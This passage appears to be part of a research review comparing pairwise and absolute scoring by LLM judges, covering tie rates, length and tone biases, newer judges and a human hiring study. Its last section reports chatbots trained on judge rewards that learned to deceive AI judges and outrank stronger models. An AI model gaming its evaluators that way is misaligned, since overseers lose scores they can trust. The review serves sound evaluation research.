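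Rounding can't explain all of the difference between the two formats, though. If the bias were 0.3 points in both, an assertive answer could not beat one that was a full point better. But in the experiment with broken formatting rules, assertive answers often won comparisons against better ones, while the scores kept the right order. Jeong and colleagues used scores weighted by probability on the adversarial pairs, so ties can't account for the pointwise advantage there. Both results suggest that tone counts for more, relative to quality, when these judges compare answers than when they score them separately.

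### Small differences in quality

A judge that ignores irrelevant differences is only useful if it still detects relevant ones. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 59.8% of pairs tied. With direct comparison, 3.9% tied.

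In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although a stored reference score favoured one of them. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it almost always chose a winner, with 78.5% accuracy. Across the experiment, accuracy ranged from 66% for small differences to 94% for large ones. So GPT-5 often gave equal scores to answers that differed in quality, at least according to the reference. If the reference favours polished answers, some of these verdicts may match it only because GPT-5 was swayed by polish too.

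Landesberg also tested choosing the best of four answers, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs. Here absolute scores did better. With GPT-5 as the judge, they achieved 80% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while comparisons achieved 69% and used twice as many tokens. Scores also did better with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (26% against 12%). These tests had only 40 and 100 prompts, so the reversal needs confirmation.

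A finer scale makes an AI judge's scores slightly more consistent with its own comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports up to 5 percentage points fewer contradictions with scores out of 100 than with scores out of 5. In *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark of serial drama, comparing two texts directly identified the better one in 85.1% of 114 pairs, and scoring each text from 1 to 5 did so in 78.9%, a difference of seven pairs.

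Instructions can also get pairwise judges to declare ties. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, wrote answers that met between zero and five requirements, so they knew which pairs were equal. With ordinary instructions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge chose a winner in 26% of its verdicts on equal pairs. Stricter instructions reduced this to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the stricter instructions also reduced how often the judge chose the better answer, from 94% to 50%, because it declared the rest ties.

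The stricter instructions again lowered correct choices on 102 new pairs from a public benchmark, from 82% to 59% for that judge and from 87% to 79% for a newer Qwen3.6 model. Encouraging ties to prevent false preferences may therefore also remove some true ones. The format sets a default balance between these two errors, and the instructions can change it.

How often a pairwise judge declares a tie also depends on the model and the task. In the same study, a small Llama model picked a winner in every equal pair, and it nearly always chose the answer in the same position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini gave two sets of answers average scores that differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, but they still picked winners, and their picks often changed when the comparison was repeated. By contrast, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) finds that AI judges of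 search results declared more ties as the results became closer in quality, and were at least 85% accurate when they picked a winner.

People behave more like the judges of search results. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines human preference data in which the median tie rate is 11.4% and ties are most common where neither side has a clear advantage.

### Newer judges

Most of the judges in the distractor experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be harder to distract. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how much 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, favoured longer answers in MT-Bench comparisons. The bias was at most about 0.01 for every judge. The paper warns that this result comes from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length.

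*Judging the Judges* (2026) used a harder test, padding answers with filler. On its scale, zero is neutral and positive values favour the longer answer:

| Judge | Bias toward padded answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | +0.44 |

The judge with the largest bias is also one of the four that Tripathi and colleagues tested, so their 35% figure may be high for judges in general. When the longer answer was also more complete, all five judges preferred it at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore tell filler from substance even when comparing answers. Both studies of length used comparisons, so they don't show whether absolute scoring would have reduced the remaining bias.

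Tang and colleagues tested 21 recent judges on 100 pairs of conversations, one of which had a single planted flaw. Each judge both compared the two conversations and scored them separately. The two formats ranked the judges similarly, with a correlation of 0.81. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversation more than 4 points higher out of 10 on average, while the gap was below 1 for the three weakest judges. The best judges' absolute scores are therefore precise enough to register a flaw of this kind. However, the flawed turn had the same tone and length as the others, so the test contained no distractor. Repeating Tripathi and colleagues' experiment on 2026 models would require adding one.

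### Side-by-side judging by people

An experiment on hiring found the opposite effect in people. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) had some participants do mathematical or verbal tasks and others act as employers. The employers knew each candidate's first-round result and earned money based on how the person they hired did in the second round.

Employers who considered one candidate at a time favoured men for mathematical tasks, even over women who had performed better. Those who saw a man and a woman together favoured neither sex and tended to choose the better performer.

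The two findings are consistent if judging options side by side gives more weight to whichever difference is easiest to see. The employers had a performance score for each candidate, so comparing candidates drew attention to the relevant difference. With two chatbot answers, tone and length are obvious, while a factual error takes work to find. If this explanation is right, comparisons should be safest when the judge can see the relevant quality directly, as with two photographs of a tidied kitchen. But hiring differs from judging text in many other ways, and the hiring experiment didn't vary how visible performance was.

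### From biased judges to trained chatbots

A judge's bias matters more if a chatbot learns to exploit it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. These judges supplied the rewards for training chatbots, mostly as absolute scores from 0 to 9.

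When the judge gave scores without reasoning first, the chatbot's rewards kept rising while the large model's ratings of its answers fell. Chatbots trained with judges that reasoned first got high ratings from the large model, but they had learned a formula for deceiving AI judges. One small Llama chatbot won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots with pairwise judges, and again a small chatbot outranked far stronger models. Absolute scoring therefore did not prevent exploitation. The experiment didn't isolate tone or length, so it can't show which format passes on more of those biases.

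The training method can also remove whatever protection rounding gives. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to a prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ into

$$\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

When a group of answers is equally good, a slight bias in their scores can have as much influence as a large one. Suppose four of eight such answers are assertive and score 6.1, while the others score 6.0. The mean is 6.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the assertive answers +1 and the others −1. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same values. Rounding 6.1 and 6.0 to whole numbers would have made them equal, but Liu and colleagues used probability-weighted averages to get a more discriminating reward.

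In this kind of training, the chatbot learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on comparisons in which, to avoid ties, the judge had to rank one answer above the other. The developers arranged 16 answers in a ring and compared each with its neighbours, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appeared once first and once second, so a preference for one position cancelled out. This would not cancel out a preference for assertive answers, and a judge that must pick a winner between two equally good answers can only use differences that don't matter.

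*SERL* (2025) controls for differences in answer length. It rewards a chatbot for the share of comparisons its answers win, but counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives shorter winners a larger reward. This works because software can measure length, but it is harder to match answers on flattery or false confidence.
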